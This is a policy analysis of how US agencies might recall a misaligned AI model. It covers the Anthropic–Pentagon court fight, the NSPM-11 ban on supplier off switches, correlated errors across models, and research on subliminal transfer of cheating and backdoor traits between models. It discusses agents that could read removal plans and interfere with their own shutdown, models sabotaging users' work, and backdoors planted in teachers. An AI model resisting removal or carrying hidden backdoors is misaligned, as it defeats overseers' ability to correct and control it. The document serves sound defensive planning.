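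From that point, how quickly the model stopped would depend on the customer. An operator who runs one copy of the model on one group of servers could probably stop it within minutes of being told. If contractors had installed copies on separate networks, officials would have to reach someone with access to each one.

### What each side told the courts

In D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued on 8 April, the appeals court in Washington told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them or their updates.

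At a March hearing in California, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude once it was running on government systems, according to S&P Global. The government also said it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the contract talks, took a harder line in a declaration to the appeals court. Anthropic quotes him as listing ways the company could affect its models before delivery and ways it could "continue to affect the functioning" of the models afterwards. He mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company answered that only the Pentagon could give such engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision. That arrangement could be useful in a recall, because the Pentagon could let in people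 who knew the model well to help stop or repair it.

The argument then moved to future versions of Claude. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges in May that the company could not "pull the plug" on operations in Iran. Without the theory that it could, he said, the government was left with the idea that "we might encode limitations into Claude that the secretary can't detect", Courthouse News reported. Anthropic pointed out that the government tests every model before using it. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that it made little difference whether the danger lay in the current model or the next one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

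The two courts reached opposite results but did not really disagree about whether Anthropic can access a deployed model. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" such access, and that the government had backed away from its earlier claim to the contrary. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

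That ruling could make a developer cautious about fixing a fault on its own initiative. The majority interpreted the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A developer that updated a model to refuse a dangerous task without telling the Pentagon might therefore count as a supply-chain risk, even if it was right about the danger. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would protect a developer that announced the change. The court was not considering a recall, and the Pentagon might well welcome a safety fix it knew about.

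### The rule against switching off military AI

President Trump had already addressed the Pentagon's worry in a directive of 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system that their people depend on for missions, or to prevent its use. They must also ensure that no one materially modifies such a system without the government's "knowledge and approval". Agencies must do this "through contractual clauses or other means". The rule applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, so it would not normally protect a chatbot at the Department of Education.

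It is not quite clear whether a supplier could have an off switch with the government's approval. In the memorandum, the words about approval come straight after "materially modify" and may not apply to disabling a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* gives a simpler version, in which nobody may disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval".

Neither document contains an exception for safety faults. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though a waiver under the memorandum lets them keep such a company for up to a year. A single emergency shutdown might not count as repeated action, but relying on that would be risky for a developer.

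The White House called for a classified annex by 3 September, which could contain an exception. It also defined "AI incident response" to include recovery from technical malfunctions, but no instruction in the public text uses the term. Officials may use the annex to set out what should happen when a developer reports a fault.

The public text requires agencies to use AI systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The government itself is therefore supposed to be able to stop the model. This changes little for a delivered model, because the developer couldn't reach it anyway. It is harder to arrange for a hosted model, because the developer controls the servers and could still cut the agency off after promising not to. The agency would need its own copy of the model to remove the developer's ability to do this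 altogether.

The June shutdown followed an order that the administration issued one week after telling agencies to make sure suppliers could not cut them off. The order led an American supplier to cut off US allies. Just Security contrasts the two actions and quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, who called the memorandum "a study in conflicting impulses". He said officials wanted as much commercial AI as possible but feared the limits that companies might build into it.

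### Should a supplier have an off switch?

The case against an off switch is strongest during combat. If a model that sorts incoming threats stopped without warning, people could die before staff took over its work. The supplier would struggle to judge that harm because it cannot see how the military is using the model. It might also be wrong about the fault that prompted the shutdown. And anyone who hacked the supplier could use the switch, much as Russian intelligence used SolarWinds' updates to get into its customers' networks. The White House evidently had this danger in mind, since its rule names adversaries alongside companies.

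A developer may be the first to know that a model is dangerous, because it trains and tests the model and sees how it behaves for many customers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in January 2026 that the company's proposed limits came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The court also treated it as undisputed that a model's unwanted behaviour is riskier when the model acts with little human supervision. If a developer learned that a model was sabotaging its users' work, the damage would continue while the developer waited for approval to switch it off.

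Anthropic has not asked for an off switch on military systems. It told the appeals court that it did not want a veto over operations, and had offered to say so in its contract. It disagreed with the Pentagon about which uses to allow, so both sides could accept an arrangement in which the developer warns of a problem and the government shuts the model off.

That arrangement would work only if somebody in government could answer quickly. The memorandum does not name an official who can approve a shutdown, and it sets no time limit for the decision. Agencies could use their contracts to name an officer whom the developer can reach at any hour. They could also agree in advance on faults serious enough for an immediate stop, such as a model copying classified files to an unauthorized location. Such an agreement might satisfy the fact sheet's requirement for "prior approval", although a strict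 reading of the memorandum would still forbid the developer from having the ability to switch the model off.

### Using several suppliers

The White House also wanted national security agencies to stop depending on one company. It gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies until 3 October to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt leading models "from multiple vendors". It did not require every system to have a second model ready. The White House said the Pentagon had already announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

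Having several suppliers should make a later removal faster. The need to approve a replacement for classified use helped slow the Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude, and next time an approved replacement may already be available. Officials might also be more willing to order a shutdown on early evidence if they knew work could continue, because a false alarm would disrupt less.

Even with a second model on the same network, staff would still have to adapt the workflows they had built around the first. A unit would get the full benefit of the second model only if it had already tried its work on it and fixed what broke. A busy unit may not want to spend time and money preparing for a recall that might never happen.

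More suppliers also mean more models to track. If each of the eight companies supplied three versions, officials would have to track 24 models, plus any that agencies had customised. The memorandum encourages agencies to customise models where commercial ones don't suit, and to share the results. It also orders "joint AI data and model exchanges" that people on several separate networks can use. A faulty model could reach more places through these exchanges, though an exchange that recorded every transfer would give officials a list of places to check.

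A removal order would also have to be more precise than "Remove everything from Anthropic," because a recall might concern one version of a company's model while its other versions stay in use. Staff who reach several models through the same chat window may not know which one they used last week. An agency could prepare by recording the exact model used for each task and a substitute that staff have tested.

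## What would make a misaligned model harder to remove than ordinary software?

A misaligned model may have influenced other models, code and settings that stay in use after officials remove it. Officials may also struggle to tell which versions have the fault and whether a replacement shares it. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, might interfere with its own removal. Ordinary software causes milder versions of some of these problems.

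### Which versions have the fault

DHS named Kaspersky in its order, and the President named Anthropic, so officials only had to recognise each company's products. CISA could be more precise about Orion because it had the tampered file's digital fingerprint. If a developer knew which version of its model introduced a fault, officials could recall that version and go back to an older one. That would disrupt agencies less than banning the whole company.

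But a fault in a model has no identifying signature, and the developer may not know where it began. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the company launched GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

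OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025 and withdrew the personality in March 2026. By the time it found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit. The company then added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, that suppressed GPT-5.5's talk of goblins without removing the habit from the weights, and it published a command for users who wanted to take the instruction out.

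If the habit had been dangerous, an order recalling only GPT-5.4 would have left in use the earlier and later versions that shared it. Officials would have needed the developer's training records to decide which versions to recall.

### Replacements may share the fault

Switching from Kaspersky to an American antivirus program ended an agency's worry about Kaspersky's ties to Russia, and switching suppliers ended the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. But the obvious replacement for a misaligned model is the same developer's next version, which may have the same fault, as GPT-5.5 did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

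CISA had a similar worry about the repaired version of Orion, but an agency could at least switch to another company's product and expect it not to contain the same backdoor.

Models from different companies are less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 71 models, when both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

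Different models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

These mistakes suggest that an agency shouldn't assume another company's model will catch or avoid the first one's errors. But they are mistakes about facts and predictions, and two models may choose the same wrong answer simply because it looks plausible, so the overlap doesn't show that rival models share hidden aims.

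Officials could measure how much models differ before choosing a backup. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their answers could be compressed together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. They picked groups of five models that differed most on this measure. By majority vote, those groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

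A replacement also has to work for the task and, on classified networks, be approved. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that in March 2026 some officials and contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. That was sensible in a contract dispute that might end in a settlement. With a misaligned model, it could leave accounts and connections in place, and someone might switch them back on too early.

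### Models trained on its outputs

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. The second model may pick up some of the first model's traits without containing any of its files. Kaspersky code inside other companies' products posed a loosely similar problem, but officials could look for a specific component.

Researchers call one version of this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too, though this training data contained no text about them.

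Later experiments tested traits closer to misalignment. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it cheated at a computer chess game it could not otherwise win. They collected 100,000 number sequences from it and trained three students on them. Control students of an unaltered teacher cheated no more than the original model did. In another experiment, they gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and trained its students only on numbers.

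*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through three separate chains of ten model generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on numbers generated by the previous one.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | Nearly every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% |
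| Answering in French after a woman's name (Dubiński and colleagues) | 95.5% of prompts | 23.5% | 0% for students when the prompt had no woman's name |
| Mentioning owls, first generation (Vo and colleagues) | Every answer | 55.6% of answers | 0% |
| Mentioning owls, tenth generation (Vo and colleagues) | Every answer | 21.1% of answers | 0% |

The conditions in these experiments favoured transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained the chess students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or number, which carry more information than its finished text. When they tried to transfer the backdoor using only the text, they needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French at most 17% of the time. They present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training. Vo and colleagues chose two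 of their three teachers because most of their outputs passed the numbers-only filter, so the rates they found may not be typical either.

Transfer is also much weaker between unrelated models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, and a student built on a different base model learned essentially nothing from it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between two model families in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between families, using small models. Among students that beat every control, the preference typically rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student started as the same model.

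Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. Critics argue that it depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model without LoRA.

During a recall, officials should probably check the developer's later versions and any fine-tuned copies first. A fine-tuned copy is made by training the recalled model further, so it starts with that model's weights and may keep its fault even without subliminal learning. A rival's model trained on some of the recalled model's answers would be a lower priority.

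Officials may not be able to tell whether a model is affected by reading its training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had student models write their own text while a misaligned teacher model only scored it, but the students still became misaligned. Because the teacher wrote none of the text, searching for its writing would have found nothing, so officials would need a record of which models took part in the training.

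In the same experiments, Askin and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on good examples, or with a well-behaved teacher, largely restored its behaviour, even when the examples concerned a different kind of task. If that held for larger models and subtler faults, an agency might be able to keep a retrained copy.

It would be hard to confirm that the repair had worked. When Vo and colleagues removed the models' usual opening instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed a trace of the trait on every prompt. Testers who looked only at answers would have missed it. They could also miss a fault that had changed slightly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait sometimes passes to a student model more strongly than the teacher's own trait does.

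*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a research survey, recommends keeping a registry of add-ons, a history of each model's training data and a way to return to earlier versions. It also recommends testing for any remaining influence. Agencies would have to start keeping these records before a recall because they could not easily reconstruct them afterwards.

### Code and settings it wrote

Much of the code that AI agents write stays in use for months. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) studied 2,802 accepted contributions to 215 open-source projects. At least five months after a project accepted the code, people or agents had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human-written lines, counting each contribution equally. The gap between agents and humans depended heavily on how the researchers measured it. The more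 important finding for a recall is that about 72% of the agents' lines remained unchanged.

Agencies have dealt before with programmers who turned out to be careless or dishonest. Colleagues can review those programmers' work, and they can review code a model wrote the same way. That code is also far easier to inspect than the model's weights.

Agencies first have to know which code the model wrote. Rahman and colleagues identified such code by the labels that agents leave in a project's records. In a sample of 325 contributions labelled as an agent's, the agent had made substantive changes to 88.9%, and 6.2% were human work. The labels are a good starting point, but they would probably miss code that an employee copied from a chat window.

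Checking settings may be more urgent than checking code. An agent with administrator privileges could have created accounts or changed who can open a file, and those changes would remain after the agent was removed, much as intruders stayed on some networks after agencies disconnected Orion. If the agent had its own account, staff could look for the changes in that account's logs. If it worked through an employee's account, they would have trouble telling its changes from the employee's.

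### Removing a model that can act

Antivirus software does not react to an agency's plan to remove it. According to Tieman and Markou, by 2026 AI agents had taken part in harmful activity that no operator had approved. OpenAI had also taken a misaligned internal model offline by then, according to *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

An agent might read the messages in which staff plan its removal, or have access to the systems they would use to remove it. Staff could plan without using the affected network, as they had to during the Orion eviction, and cut off the agent's access before announcing the recall. They should also avoid asking the model to list its own deployments.

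However, a model can act only while a computer is running it, so if officials know where every copy is, they can stop the servers, whatever the model's aims. Many government deployments also give the model little opportunity to act. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and had not connected it to anything that could launch a weapon. Removing a model like that is much closer to removing ordinary software than removing an agent that manages a network would be.

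### Proposals for withdrawing deployed models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early plan for developers who discover a danger after release, adapted from the way security teams respond to intrusions. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, disable features, prohibit risky uses or shut the model down. A shutdown could include earlier versions if nobody knew whether going back to them would solve the problem, as in the goblin case.

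They urged developers to prepare by deciding what would trigger each step, naming who would make the decision and arranging fallbacks for customers. They also wanted contracts to say that the developer could withdraw the model. For national security agencies, such a term now conflicts with the June 2026 rule against supplier off switches.

O'Brien and colleagues expected withdrawals to become harder as more customers relied on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. Their plan for withdrawing models did not cover those with downloadable weights.

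Later publications kept the idea but left many details unspecified. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the call for thresholds and continuous monitoring. By the end of 2025, at least one developer had promised to take a model off the market "as a last resort". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised that promise because the developer had not said what would trigger the removal or how it would work.

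*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes recall among the options when a model's risk remains unacceptable after the developer has tried to reduce it, along with adding safeguards and halting deployment. On 10 June 2026, two days before the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, Just Security reported. Such tests could give officials evidence for a recall, but a test for dangerous abilities might not reveal misalignment.

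Any of these plans would have to specify who may keep using the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In one, a company limits how much most customers can use its model but exempts services such as emergency responders. In the other, a company considers keeping some trusted customers connected but cuts everyone off because attackers might break into their accounts.

### Counting deployment-days

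Even a few exemptions can account for much of the total exposure to a faulty model. Suppose the government has 100 deployments of a misaligned model. It stops the 60 hosted ones on day 1 and removes the 30 embedded ones at an even pace over 180 days, so each runs for 90 days on average. The other 10 have exemptions and run until day 220. One deployment running for one day counts as one deployment-day.

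| Deployments | Number | Average days running | Deployment-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1.2% |
| Embedded | 30 | 90 | 2,700 | 54.4% |
| Exempt | 10 | 220 | 2,200 | 44.4% |
| Total | 100 | | 4,960 | 100% |

After one day, officials could truthfully announce that they had removed 60% of the deployments, but those deployments account for only about 1% of the total exposure. By day 180, they could announce that they had removed 90%, but about 92% of the exposure would already have happened.

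Officials could save more deployment-days by finding embedded copies sooner and preparing replacements for exempt users than by shutting down hosted models faster. Removing the embedded models in 90 days instead of 180 would save 1,350 deployment-days, and ending the exemptions at day 110 would save 1,100. Stopping the hosted models in an hour instead of a day would save fewer than 60.

This count treats every deployment as equally dangerous. If each hosted deployment handled 100 times as much work as each of the others, the hosted group would account for 55% of the exposure, and a fast shutdown would matter a great deal. An exempt deployment could also do harm out of proportion to its share of the count, since agencies tend to request exemptions for their most critical work. To weight the count, officials would need to know how heavily each deployment was used and what damage a fault there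 could do.
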